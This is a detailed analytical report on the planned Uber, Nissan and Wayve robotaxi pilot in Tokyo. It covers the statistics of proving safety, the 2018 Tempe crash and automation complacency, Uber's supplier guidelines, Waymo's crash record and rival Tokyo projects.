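Kersley's explanation seems more complete. The private hire rules explain why these cars need a driver, but not why the companies chose to operate under those rules. The cars may have been ready to drive alone and held back only by the missing guidance, or they may not have been ready, in which case the companies didn't have to reveal it. Outsiders can't tell which without figures on how often the drivers intervened.

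The committee recommended that the government let TfL issue and withdraw permits and limit fleet sizes under the full regulations planned for 2027, EconoTimes reported. On 3 December the London Assembly also called for research into a model led by public transport, in *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* (2026).

### What carries over to Tokyo

The app is probably the part of the London service that will transfer best to Tokyo. Uber has now used it in regular service to match passengers with Wayve's cars, unlock the doors and start trips. Passengers in London can refuse a robotaxi, and those in Tokyo will probably be able to as well, though Uber has not confirmed this. A screen in 64 languages would suit Tokyo's many foreign visitors.

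Results from London are a partial guide to how the software will perform in Tokyo. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, said that the same software had driven in Tokyo, Milan and Montana, which gave the company confidence to launch in London, according to TechRound. But the companies have not said whether the London and Tokyo services will use the same version. Wayve has also trained its system on London's roads since 2018, about seven years longer than it has been testing in Japan. Good results in London would therefore be only moderately encouraging, but if the cars often need help there, they will probably need at least as much in Tokyo.

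Driving on the left in London helps prepare Wayve's system for Tokyo, and the city's crowds may help too. Kendall told CBS News that London has more than ten times as many cyclists and pedestrians as places like San Francisco, and more than ten times the roadworks. He didn't explain how Wayve got these figures, but practice around cyclists should be useful in Tokyo. Practice on roundabouts will be much less useful, because Tokyo has very few.

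Road signs and traffic signals differ between Britain and Japan. Britain's stop sign is an octagon, while Japan's is a downward-pointing red triangle. British traffic lights show red and amber together before green, while Japanese ones go straight from red to green. Wayve's model has to learn these differences from Japanese driving, and the London service gives it no practice at doing so.

**The car** is also different. London's Ford Mach-E and Tokyo's Nissan Leaf brake and steer differently, and their cameras are in different positions. Wayve describes the London car's equipment only as "surround sensors", so it is unclear how closely it matches the Leaf's cameras, radar and lidar. A low intervention rate in the Mach-E would still need to be confirmed in the Leaf.

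Passengers in both cities will see a professional driver at the wheel, but the drivers in Tokyo will work for Hinomaru Kotsu, under rules that may differ from London's. If one company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy and another tells them to wait until there is a clear risk, the first will record more interventions even if the software drives equally well. The partners would therefore need common rules before they could compare interventions in the two cities.

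TfL's approval has no legal force in Japan. TfL can block a British permit for driverless service by withholding consent, while in Tokyo the public safety commission makes the decision and only has to consult the local mayors.

London's timetable is perhaps a better guide to the Tokyo pilot than London's rules are. In June 2025 Wayve and Uber announced plans for Level 4 trials in Britain, and the government said it would allow small driverless services from spring 2026. The first public rides came 15 months after the announcement, with a driver in every car. In Tokyo the partners gave themselves about nine months, but their plan was less ambitious because it included safety operators from the start.

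## How could anyone tell whether the service is safe?

If the Tokyo pilot carried passengers for three months without injuring anyone, that would be only weak evidence that the software drives safely. Serious crashes are rare even among ordinary drivers, and a small fleet doesn't travel far enough in three months to have many. The safety operators would also have prevented some crashes.

### Why a clean record proves little

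Crashes killed 2,547 people on Japan's roads in 2025 and injured 338,508, according to the Digital Society Promotion Council. If Japan's vehicles cover 700 billion kilometres a year, which is a round figure for illustration and not an official count, that is about one death for every 275 million kilometres and one injured person for every 2.1 million.

The size of the Tokyo fleet is unknown, but a hypothetical fleet of 15 cars, each driving 200 kilometres a day, would cover 270,000 kilometres in 90 days. Ordinary drivers would have about an 88 percent chance of covering that distance without an injury, and cars five times as dangerous would still have a 52 percent chance.

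Statisticians have a shortcut for such cases, the **rule of three**. If events happen at a steady average rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of driving n kilometres without one is about e^(−λn). This chance falls to 5 percent when λn is about 3, so:

upper bound on the rate ≈ 3/n

After 270,000 kilometres without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 11 injured people per million kilometres, or 23 times the rate for human drivers. If the true rate were higher than that, there would have been less than a 5 percent chance of driving that far without an injury.

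To bring the bound down to the human rate, the fleet has to drive three times the distance that human drivers average per event. The table shows how long that takes. Its middle row uses Waymo's estimate that human drivers in its American cities have 0.21 crashes causing serious injury or worse per million miles.

| Outcome | Human rate | Distance needed without an event | Time for 15 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
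| Death (Japan) | One per 275 million km | 824 million km | About 750 years |
| Crash with serious injury or worse (US cities) | One per 7.7 million km | 23 million km | 21 years |
| Injured person (Japan) | One per 2.1 million km | 6.2 million km | Nearly 6 years |

The Japanese rows are rough estimates. If the true distance driven were 20 percent lower than assumed, the times would be 20 percent shorter. The rows also count casualties rather than crashes, because the council doesn't give the number of injury crashes. One crash can injure several people, but it can also involve several vehicles, so the two errors partly cancel. Crowded Tokyo streets probably produce more injuries and fewer deaths per kilometre than the national average, which would shorten the time in the last row and lengthen the time in the first.

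The test is also hard to pass. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of covering the whole distance without an event. A single injury would raise the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so the fleet would need about nine years instead of six, although the injury wouldn't prove that the cars were dangerous. By then Wayve would have replaced its driving model many times, and an old version's record is only indirect evidence about a new one.

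A larger fleet of a thousand cars would cover the distance needed to assess the risk of injuries in about a month, but it would need more than 11 years to do the same for deaths.

Minor events provide evidence sooner. If each car brakes hard once every 1,000 kilometres, the 15 cars will together record 100 such events in about five weeks, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20 percent. But someone would have to show that hard braking predicts injuries, because a cautious car might brake hard often and almost never hit anyone.

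The council also notes that drivers had broken the law in about 96 percent of fatal crashes. Software that obeys the law could therefore prevent many deaths, though certainly fewer than 96 percent, since it may make mistakes that people don't.

### How the safety operator changes the count

In a supervised car, a dangerous mistake by the software leads to a crash only if the operator fails to correct it. If the software makes d such mistakes per million kilometres and operators correct a share c of them, it causes d × (1 − c) crashes per million kilometres.

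Suppose d is 5 and the operators catch 90 percent. The cars then have 0.5 crashes per million kilometres, roughly the human injury rate above. If d is 50 and the operators catch 99 percent, the crash rate is the same, so a passenger, or a journalist with only the crash figures, couldn't tell the two systems apart. Without an operator, though, the second system would be ten times as dangerous as the first and about 100 times as dangerous as a human driver.

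The number of interventions is a better guide to safety. The Next Web said it matters more than fleet size in London, because the credibility of a later application for a driverless permit will depend on it. But an intervention doesn't necessarily prevent a crash, and cautious operators intervene more often than relaxed ones. A falling rate could mean that the software has improved or that the operators have grown used to it.

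Developers can learn more from interventions by simulating what would have happened if the operator had done nothing. For example, the car might have stopped by itself in nine cases out of ten and hit a cyclist in the tenth. The result depends on how realistically the simulation predicts the cyclist's behaviour, so outsiders would need to know how the developer tested the simulation. Developers also have to search the rest of the driving for near misses, because dangers the operator fails to notice don't lead to interventions and so aren't counted.

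Kaity Fischer, Wayve's vice-president of operations, told CNN in a report carried by ABC 17 News that the company expects supervised rides to help it "build a safety case". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. Supervised rides are a good way to find mistakes to correct, and finding few over a long distance would strengthen the case. However, supervised rides can't directly measure how often the car would crash with nobody at the wheel.

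### Attention and the death of Elaine Herzberg

How many mistakes operators catch depends on their attention, and people are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails. Uber has direct experience of this. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from its former self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had not programmed the software to recognise and react to jaywalkers, as Fortune (2019) reported from the investigators' documents.

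By the time the software detected that a collision was imminent, the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent one. Uber had designed it to wait a second in such situations to avoid braking hard for false alarms. It was also designed not to use emergency braking merely to soften an impact, so the operator had to deal with the emergency.

She was streaming a video on her phone. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, at one point for 26.5 seconds straight, and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

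The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of operators and its failure to guard against **automation complacency**, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. Other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's oversight of testing was weak.

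Uber had removed several safeguards before the crash:

- About five months earlier, it had gone from two operators in each car to one.
- It had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.
- It had switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Later simulations and track tests suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or reduced its severity.

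Researchers have found automation complacency in air traffic control, aviation, simulated industrial monitoring and driving. The NTSB had already cited overreliance on automation in two crashes of Level 2 cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. According to its review of the research, operators are worse at detecting failures when a system seldom fails. Improving the software can therefore make its remaining mistakes more dangerous, at least while safety depends on a person catching them.

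Visual Expert, a human factors site, finds it surprising that the NTSB accepted this research but still named the operator's conduct as the probable cause and the company's failings only as contributing factors. It cites evidence that even fairly short monitoring sessions reduce vigilance and slow reactions. The criticism seems fair as far as prevention is concerned, because a company that knows how attention fades can't rely on rules alone, even though this operator was plainly breaking them.

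The NTSB also ruled out fatigue, the operator's driving experience and her knowledge of the system as factors. Hinomaru Kotsu's drivers will know Tokyo's streets well, but that doesn't protect them from complacency. A car at 40 km/h travels 56 metres during a five-second glance at a phone.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two operators in each car and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. If the operator in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system immediately alerted the operator and reported it to a supervisor. The Tokyo partners haven't announced whether their cars will have such monitoring, how long operators' shifts will be, or whether the Leaf's own emergency braking will stay on. Nvidia's reference design includes sensors inside the cabin, so the cars may already have the equipment to monitor operators.

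### What Uber now requires of its suppliers

As Wayve noted at the London launch, every self-driving car on Uber's network has to meet the platform's safety guidelines. Uber (2025) issued the current version in December 2025. A supplier goes through three phases:

1. **Planning.** The supplier describes the proposed service and writes a Safety Plan, which covers its safety methods, compliance with the law, response to incidents and the figures it will report.
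2. **Demonstration.** Uber's safety team visits the site, watches the cars and discusses the plan. It then recommends whether to admit the supplier.
3. **Operation.** The supplier reports collisions, safety incidents, traffic citations, complaints and other indicators every month. It also attends periodic safety reviews.

The guidelines describe background checks and training for safety operators, who start in the classroom, move to a closed course and then drive on roads under supervision. They also cover regular breaks, limits on working hours, a ban on hand-held devices, and systems that detect prolonged inattention and sound an alert. Much of this addresses what went wrong in Tempe. Uber acknowledges that operators find it harder to stay focused when they have to intervene less often.

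However, Uber presents these measures as examples of industry practice, not fixed requirements. Uber (2026) repeated in an April summary that it doesn't prescribe "a single safety standard or a singular metric and threshold" for all suppliers. Its team judges whether a supplier's plan is credible but doesn't verify the assumptions and evidence behind it. The supplier has to certify that its vehicles are safe enough for public roads.

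Uber argues that suppliers know their operations best and that different services need different measures. This is reasonable for a platform that admits both taxis and pavement robots. The review should catch a company with no serious plan for training operators or handling a collision. But a car can appear in the app without Uber having measured its crash risk. Uber also has an interest in the outcome because it has invested in Wayve. The monthly reports go to Uber, and the guidelines don't require anyone to publish them.

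The Tokyo arrangement could also make it unclear who is responsible, because Wayve supplies the software and Hinomaru Kotsu supplies the operators. Under the guidelines, whichever organisation submits the Safety Plan remains responsible for tasks it gives to others. The partners haven't said which of them submits it.

Uber recommends that suppliers move to driverless service in stages and set entry criteria for each, including pass marks for crashes, near misses and compliance with traffic law. If Wayve follows this advice, it will have numerical targets for the Tokyo cars before anyone removes the operator. Publishing them in advance would make it much harder to lower them later.

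### Can anyone explain an end-to-end model's mistakes?

After the Tempe crash, investigators could trace the failure through the software's separate stages. The software had detected an object, misclassified it and failed to predict its path. Uber then changed how the software tracked objects and made it allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere.

An end-to-end model may not leave such a trail. The Digital Society Promotion Council considers it difficult to establish afterwards why any AI-based system made a decision, especially in end-to-end driving. In a 2026 comparison, the transport ministry rated crash analysis as "possible" for rule-based systems and "difficult" for AI-based ones. The engineer who rode with Wayve in Leonberg had similar doubts before the ride, and wrote in Driving Vision News (2026) that "black-box" slogans about end-to-end driving raise as many questions as they answer.

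A self-driving car could have a good safety record even if nobody can inspect how it makes decisions. Nobody can inspect a human driver's reasoning either, but insurers still know roughly how often people crash. Explanations are especially valuable, though, when there is little driving data. If engineers know why a car turned too early, they can judge whether it will do so again without waiting for it to make more turns.

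Wayve answers the objection partly with LINGO, its language model for explaining driving. Fortune (2023) reported that the first version was about 60 percent as accurate as a human. Later versions are probably much better, but even a convincing explanation may not give the real reason for what the car did.

Experiments offer stronger evidence. If Wayve keeps the sensor recordings and the exact version of the model, engineers can rerun a scene and change one thing at a time. If the car failed to stop for a cyclist beside a parked van, they could remove the van, brighten the scene or move the cyclist half a metre, then see which change makes the car stop. Wayve's GAIA simulators can generate such variations. These tests could identify the conditions that lead to the mistake and check whether retraining has removed it, though they wouldn't fully reveal the model's reasoning.

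Simulation can also cover many more dangerous situations than a fleet will meet on the road, but Wayve published no figures with its claim that its simulations closely match real driving. Wayve could test this claim by predicting the rate of hard braking or interventions in a new district before its cars go there, then publishing both the prediction and the result.

Wayve calls its approach to safety assurance Safety 2.0, and has developed some of its methods with the University of Warwick. The university's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) announced the partners' standard way to test the datasets behind self-driving systems, based on the operational design domain (the conditions in which a system is designed to drive). This could mean checking whether the dataset for a Tokyo model has enough examples of narrow streets at night in the rain, not just enough of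 each condition separately. A Warwick professor presented the framework to the United Nations body that develops international vehicle rules.

The work is part of DriveSafeAI, a wider project covering scenario generation, system architecture, model evaluation and simulation validation, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Zenzic's *DriveSafeAI* lists Wayve as the project's leader. When the project began, an independent advisory committee was also due to give it feedback (James, 2023).

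The methods are serious and Warwick has expertise in testing automated vehicles, but Wayve leads the project, so it is not an independent check of Wayve's product. An independent tester would choose the scenarios, run them on the software version passengers will use and be free to publish the failures. No results from such testing of the Wayve AI Driver appear to be public.

Like Wayve, Waymo chooses its own methods. It uses twelve criteria to decide whether its system is ready and acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to make that decision (Waymo, 2025). But Waymo has an advantage because it can now compare its decision with a long record of driverless service.

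### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo has the strongest published safety record of any robotaxi company. Its peer-reviewed study in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles (91 million kilometres) with nobody behind the wheel. It sorts crashes into eleven groups and compares Waymo's rates with those of human drivers, estimated from police-reported crashes and state mileage data.

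According to Human Progress, Waymo had 96 percent fewer intersection crashes involving injuries than the human benchmark, 92 percent fewer crashes with pedestrians and 82 percent fewer with cyclists. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries.

Waymo has an interest in these results, so an outside study is useful. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reported 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

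Crash reports for human drivers and automated cars weren't directly comparable. About half of all crashes with human drivers go unreported, while companies had to report even minor incidents with automated cars, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway. The IIHS researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads. They judged that only 22 percent of the remaining 736 automated crashes were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report. These included 89 crashes with Waymo cars, 64 of them in driverless operation.

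The results varied widely between cities:

| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher, from a small sample |

A good average can therefore hide a weaker result in one place, which is a reason to be careful about using London's results to judge Tokyo. The study also depends on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily. Other companies didn't provide theirs, so the researchers couldn't calculate those companies' crash rates.

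Waymo's newer figures cover more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026. They show 94 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had, according to EVwire, and 82 percent fewer that caused any injury. The 82 percent figure is very close to the IIHS result for the earlier period, which makes it more credible. Waymo estimated that human drivers would have had 45 more of the most serious crashes over the same distance. This implies about 48 for human drivers and three for Waymo, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

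Even this record, at 354 million kilometres, covers less than half the distance needed to show a fatality rate as low as the Japanese rate in the earlier example, and that distance assumes no deaths. The record also does not transfer to Wayve, which uses different software and sensors and drives on different roads. But it does show that a robotaxi can be much safer than human drivers and that a company can produce good evidence of this.

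A small pilot couldn't reproduce that evidence quickly. At the driverless rate in the IIHS study, the hypothetical 15 cars would have about 0.9 police-reportable crashes a year, compared with 2.7 at the human rate. Even at the human rate, they would have a one in four chance of no more than one crash in a year, so a year with a single crash would be consistent with either rate.

### What the Tokyo partners would have to publish

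Waymo publishes its driverless mileage by city, which is the most basic requirement for calculating a crash rate. The Tokyo partners would need to publish rather more, because their cars have operators:

| Information | Why outsiders need it |
|---|---|
| Distance driven by the software and by the operator, by ward and month | Without it, nobody can calculate a rate or tell whether the software drives the hard parts |
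| Every collision, including those just after an operator took over | An operator's last-second takeover shouldn't remove a crash from the software's record |
| Interventions, with the reasons and the rules for operators | A change in the rules can look like a change in the software |
| Simulated outcomes of interventions, with evidence that the simulator is accurate | These help separate prevented crashes from excessive caution |
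| Operators' shift lengths and inattention alerts | The crash record depends partly on how well they watch |
| Software versions and the dates of major changes | Results for one version may not apply to the next |
| How Uber chooses trips for the robotaxis | Easy routes make any driver look better |
| Targets for removing the operator, published in advance | Outsiders can check whether the cars meet them |

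Judging the service's safety would also require a fair human benchmark. The partners have an unusual advantage here because Hinomaru Kotsu runs ordinary taxis in Tokyo and presumably keeps records of their mileage and collisions. Comparing the robotaxis with those taxis, in the same wards and at the same hours, would be much fairer than comparing them with figures for all of Japan. The company would have to count minor scrapes the same way for both fleets. An outside researcher should check the records, since a taxi driver may not report a scratched bumper that a robotaxi's sensors would detect.

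Some of this information is commercially sensitive, and detailed trip records could reveal where passengers live. Publishing monthly totals for each ward instead would avoid most of the privacy problem. An independent body, such as a university without financial ties to the partners, could examine the full recordings in confidence and publish its findings.

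## How does the plan compare with other robotaxi projects in Tokyo?

Waymo is well ahead of Uber, Nissan and Wayve in Tokyo. It has been testing there since April 2025 with the taxi company Nihon Kotsu and the booking app GO. Waymo and its partners plan to carry passengers without a driver in 2027. Several smaller projects have also put automated cars on the city's streets, but none is known to run a driverless taxi service.

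### Waymo, GO and Nihon Kotsu

The three companies announced their partnership in December 2024. James reported in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International that Nihon Kotsu's drivers would first drive Waymo's electric Jaguar I-Paces manually to map Minato, Shinjuku, Shibuya, Chiyoda, Chuo, Shinagawa and Koto. These seven wards cover about 141 square kilometres, a little under a quarter of the area of Tokyo's 23 wards. The cars now drive themselves while a Nihon Kotsu driver supervises, much as Hinomaru Kotsu's drivers will in the Leaf.

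On 14 September 2026 the companies "officially agreed to prepare" for a commercial driverless service in 2027, according to Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027 with Nihon Kotsu*. The wording is about as cautious as that of the Uber, Nissan and Wayve memorandum. The date depends on national and local approval, and on the companies finishing their checks of the technology and their joint operations. In January, Mai Niizoe, a Tokyo researcher, said the government probably wanted to see Japan's first robotaxis by 2027 (Malay Mail, 2026). The government's interest may help with the paperwork, but the cars must still meet the permit conditions.

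The rest of the plan is much more specific than Uber's. The service would run day and night, starting with a small fleet and growing to around 100 cars in "key Tokyo neighborhoods". Waymo's American cars average at most 167 rides each a week, and at that rate 100 cars would provide about 16,700. Passengers could book through either the GO or the Waymo app, and GO would offer ordinary taxis alongside the robotaxis. Fares would stay as they are now, according to Ishii (2026) in the business magazine Toyo Keizai (*自動運転タクシーが2027年いよいよ東京を走る｢Waymo｣日本交通､GOが描く商用化への道*).

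Qingshan (2026), in *Waymo宣布拟2027年在东京落地无人驾驶网约车服务*, describes how the companies divide the work:

- Waymo supplies the driving technology, the infrastructure that supports it and the system for managing the cars.
- GO works with the taxi operators and leads the design of the service.
- Nihon Kotsu handles daily operations, depots and local customer support.

Nihon Kotsu's job is therefore similar to Hinomaru Kotsu's. However, the GO app grew partly out of Nihon Kotsu's booking business, so Nihon Kotsu has closer ties to GO than Hinomaru Kotsu has to Uber.

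### What Toyota and Waymo announced

On 30 October 2026, Toyota and Waymo announced that they would begin operating automated versions of the bZ4X, an electric Toyota, in Japan in 2027. Waymo (2025) had announced the companies' preliminary agreement to explore working together in April 2025.

News agencies again claimed more than the companies did. *Toyota, Waymo to Start Driverless Taxi Operations in Japan* (2026), a Jiji Press report, said that Toyota would launch the country's first driverless taxis in 2027. In its English release, Toyota (2026) promises only "initial operations to test and validate" the cars that year. The Japanese version, *トヨタ自動車とWaymo、安全な交通社会とすべての人の移動の自由に向け、自動運転分野における協業を拡大* (2026), is slightly broader, describing initial operations that include testing and validation. Neither release gives a date for carrying the first passenger.

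It is also unclear whether these cars will drive in Tokyo. The companies had not decided where to operate them, according to News On Japan's *Toyota to Launch Self-Driving Taxis in 2027*, and Waymo's September announcement didn't name the car for the Tokyo launch. The bZ4X would be an obvious choice, since Jaguar no longer makes the I-Pace and Toyota can build a right-hand-drive car in large numbers. Toyota will assemble the car and fit Waymo's equipment at its Takaoka plant in Aichi Prefecture. After Japan, the companies plan to take it to Britain and other markets.

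Toyota, Japan's largest carmaker, is working with Waymo, the strongest rival to Nissan's pilot. The two companies are also exploring automated driving for privately owned cars, where Nissan already has a production agreement with Wayve and a date for its first models.

### Smaller projects in Tokyo and Yokohama

**Nuro**, an American developer, announced its Tokyo tests in *One Model, All Roads* on 11 March 2026, one day before Uber, Nissan and Wayve announced their plan. Claims Journal's *Nuro's Self-Driving Car Tech Hits Tokyo Streets in First International Deployment* (2026) reported that Nuro did not train its system on any Japanese driving data. This is a stricter version of "zero-shot" driving than Wayve's, which can include cities where Wayve already has data. But Engadget's *NVIDIA- and Uber-backed Nuro is testing autonomous vehicles in Tokyo* reported that Nuro was testing only a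 "handful" of cars, all with safety drivers. Without an intervention rate, Nuro's claim is as hard to assess as Wayve's.

Nuro has not announced a taxi service in Tokyo. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Chapin, called Japanese carmakers "very interesting potential customers" in Bloomberg's *US Self-Driving Startup Nuro Begins Testing on Tokyo Streets* (2026), which suggests Nuro may prefer to license its software there, as Wayve does. Toyota has invested in Nuro. Uber has invested in both Nuro and Wayve, so it could use Nuro if it wanted a second supplier in Tokyo.

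**Tier IV**, the Japanese developer with permits in Shiojiri, had the most ambitious early plan. In 2024 it planned to offer robotaxis in Tokyo's major districts by 2025 and across the metropolitan area by 2027, according to Safe Car News. It tested JPN Taxi cars, the tall Toyotas that many Tokyo taxi companies use, in about 500 traffic scenarios in Odaiba and Nishi-Shinjuku. The scenarios included turning at junctions and dealing with parked vehicles, and operators could take over when a situation went beyond the conditions the cars were designed to handle, James reported. In Odaiba, passengers chose their destination by speaking to the car.

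Tier IV does not appear to have opened the wider service it planned for 2025. Its next known Tokyo project was a shuttle for government staff, which began on 20 November 2025 with Suzuki Solio cars on a 3.5-kilometre route between National Diet buildings, according to EVMagz. The economy ministry wanted to use the results to help public bodies buy automated vehicles.

**Monet**, a joint venture of SoftBank, Toyota and other carmakers, has carried members of the public on the Tokyo waterfront. A two-month trial in early 2025 served about 1,200 people, and 80 percent of survey respondents wanted to keep using it, according to SoftBank News' *Joint Venture that Includes SoftBank Corp. and Toyota Motor Corporation* (2025). Monet planned to start a longer, free service on 4 August, with two Toyota Sienna minivans and a human in the driver's seat.

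Monet's service had 11 stops, and SoftBank's figure of 110 routes counts each possible trip from one stop to another (11 × 10). The Uber pilot would be considerably more demanding if passengers could choose any address. Monet's service was due to end on 19 December 2025, and no later one has been found. In 2024, The Asia Business Daily's *Free Service Starts This Summer in Tokyo Odaiba* described the cars as having Level 4 technology, supplied by the American company May Mobility. The 2025 service was Level 2, which is less automated than that report had suggested.

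**Nissan** has an automated taxi project in Yokohama, separate from its work with Wayve. It first tested an app-booked service there in 2018 with the internet company DeNA. In March 2025 it drove a Serena minivan through the Minato Mirai district with nobody in the driver's seat, using 14 cameras, nine radar sensors and six lidars. For a trial from late November 2025 to the end of January 2026, it recruited about 300 members of the public to ride in up to five Serenas with safety drivers.

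Nissan aims to offer automated services in three or four municipalities from fiscal 2027. The company has some experience of remote monitoring, picking up passengers and running cars with no one in the driver's seat, which could help the Tokyo pilot. But outsiders can learn little about the Leaf from the Yokohama results, because the Serenas there use Nissan's own driving system and far more lidar than the Leaf.

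### The projects side by side

| Software | Car | Taxi operator | App | Human on board | Stated driverless date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayve | Nissan Leaf | Hinomaru Kotsu | Uber | Yes, in the first phase | None | Planned; no start or delay known |
| Waymo | Jaguar I-Pace in tests; launch car not named | Nihon Kotsu | GO and Waymo | Yes, in tests | 2027 | Testing and seeking permits |
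| Waymo, with Toyota | Toyota bZ4X | Not named | Not named | Not stated for 2027 | No passenger date; operations begin in 2027 | Announced |
| Nuro | Not named | None announced | None announced | Yes | None | Tests announced in March; no service known |
| Tier IV | JPN Taxi; Suzuki Solio | Nihon Kotsu, in early tests | None known | Yes, in robotaxi tests | None found | No public robotaxi service known |
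| May Mobility, for Monet | Toyota Sienna | None named | GO and Monet's website | Yes | None | Last known service was due to end in December 2025 |
| Nissan (Yokohama) | Nissan Serena | None named | Booking for recruited passengers | Yes, in the public trial | Services planned from fiscal 2027 | No driverless taxi service known |

### Is it an advantage to drive without maps?

Waymo and Wayve both began testing in Japan in early 2025, so Tokyo allows an unusually direct comparison between expanding with maps and without them. Waymo's partners had to map the streets before its cars could drive themselves, a stage Wayve could skip. Even so, Wayve's partners plan only supervised rides for late 2026, while Waymo's partners hope to remove the driver in 2027.

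Avoiding maps has not put Wayve ahead in Tokyo, perhaps because mapping wasn't the slow part. Waymo arrived with a system that already drove without a human in American cities, and much of its remaining work is validation and permits. Wayve will have to do that work too, and a driverless permit would still limit where its cars could go.

The cost of a map also matters least in central Tokyo, because many cars can share it. If mapping an area cost 50 million yen (an invented figure), that would be 500,000 yen per car for a fleet of 100, but 10 million yen per car for a fleet of five in a small town. Wayve's approach should become more valuable as Nissan moves beyond the big cities, and especially in privately owned cars, whose owners expect to drive anywhere. Within seven dense wards, a map is a modest expense that gives the car a useful second source of information, for example about where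 a stop line is when a lorry hides it.

### One supplier or a chain of companies?

Waymo supplies the software, sensors and fleet management system together, whereas the Uber pilot divides this work among several companies. This division increases the risk that no company will take responsibility for a fault. If a car stopped on a pedestrian crossing and didn't move, for example, Waymo could examine the sensor recordings, the driving decisions and its own fleet records. Wayve might need vehicle data from Nissan and trip data from Uber to establish whether the cause was the model, the brakes or a cancelled booking.

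A chain of partners has commercial advantages, though. Uber and Wayve can each bring in another partner if one disappoints. Nissan can spread development costs over consumer cars, while Waymo has so far earned its fares from vehicles made specially for its fleet. A taxi company might also prefer not to depend on a single supplier that, like Waymo, runs its own booking app.

The contrast with Waymo is only partial, because Waymo depends on Nihon Kotsu and GO in Tokyo, and its agreement with Toyota gives a carmaker a larger part in its production. Before Waymo's cars arrived, Nihon Kotsu also ran robotaxi tests for another developer, Tier IV, according to *Japan to launch self-driving EV taxi service in Tokyo*.

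### How much does driverless experience elsewhere count?

Waymo's clearest advantage is its experience running cars without a driver. It served ten American cities in March 2026 (Waymo, 2026) and 15 by September. Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June, about 50 million more than three months earlier. The hypothetical fleet of 15 Tokyo cars would need about 73 years to cover those 50 million miles. Wayve has no comparable record because its public rides still have a human at the wheel.

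Waymo's experience includes rescuing stranded cars, talking to passengers remotely and dealing with police officers at closed roads. Wayve's partners can't learn all of this while a driver in the car sorts out the problems. But all 15 cities are in the United States, where cars drive on the right, and few of their streets are as narrow as Tokyo's back streets. Waymo's American record makes success in Tokyo more likely but doesn't replace local evidence, and after 17 months of tests there, its cars still had drivers on board.

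Waymo seems considerably more likely than Wayve to offer Tokyo its first driverless taxi rides, because the authorities have to approve a service on evidence and Waymo has much more of it. A launch by the end of 2027 is still far from certain. Wayve can fairly argue that its model has learned from driving in many more countries than Waymo's, including Japan, and that having no driverless record doesn't mean it drives badly. Wayve and Nissan have a better chance of leading later, if cheap cars and quick expansion come to matter more than an early start.

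### Why foreign driving software worries the government

Four of the six software developers in the table are foreign. Wayve is British, while Waymo, Nuro and May Mobility are American. Only Tier IV and Nissan's Yokohama project use Japanese driving systems.

The government has treated this kind of dependence as an industrial problem since at least May 2024, when the economy and transport ministries published a digital strategy for vehicles in response to the progress of American and Chinese companies. By 2030, they wanted Japanese carmakers to have 30 percent of the world market for software-defined vehicles, whose functions can change through updates. If software becomes the most valuable part of a car, Japan could lose much of the profit even if it keeps its factories.

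Robotaxis also raise more immediate concerns. A city that relies on them could lose part of its transport if a foreign supplier went bankrupt, raised its prices or stopped sending updates. The supplier's government might also restrict exports of the technology. The cars record Japanese streets in great detail, and the lessons from their driving may mostly benefit engineers abroad. These are possible risks, and no accusation against Waymo or Wayve is intended. Contracts could reduce some of them, for example by requiring the supplier to store recordings in Japan and give long notice before ending support.

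The government has supported domestic alternatives, but on a small scale. The economy ministry awarded Tier IV up to 700 million yen, about $4.5 million, for fiscal 2024. Wayve's February 2026 funding round was more than 250 times as large. One strong argument for Tier IV is that Autoware, the core of its system, is open-source, so Japanese engineers can inspect and change it, and no foreign company can take it away. But this matters little to passengers while Tier IV cannot yet offer them a taxi.

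A Nissan car with British software partly meets the government's concerns. Japanese companies make the vehicle, employ the drivers and hold the taxi licence. Nissan and SoftBank also own shares in Wayve, which may give them some influence. But the driving model runs on Nvidia computers and belongs to Wayve, so the Leaf could no longer drive itself if Wayve withdrew.

The Toyota and Waymo project has the same weakness because it uses American software in a car built in Aichi. But Toyota plans to start making passenger cars in 2028 with a self-driving system based on its own AI, according to *Toyota, Waymo to Start Driverless Taxi Operations in Japan*. It can learn from Waymo's service while it develops a replacement, at least for private cars. Nissan could protect itself in a similar way with its Yokohama system, but it has not said whether it would ever use that system in place of Wayve's.

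## What could the pilot change for taxi drivers and passengers?

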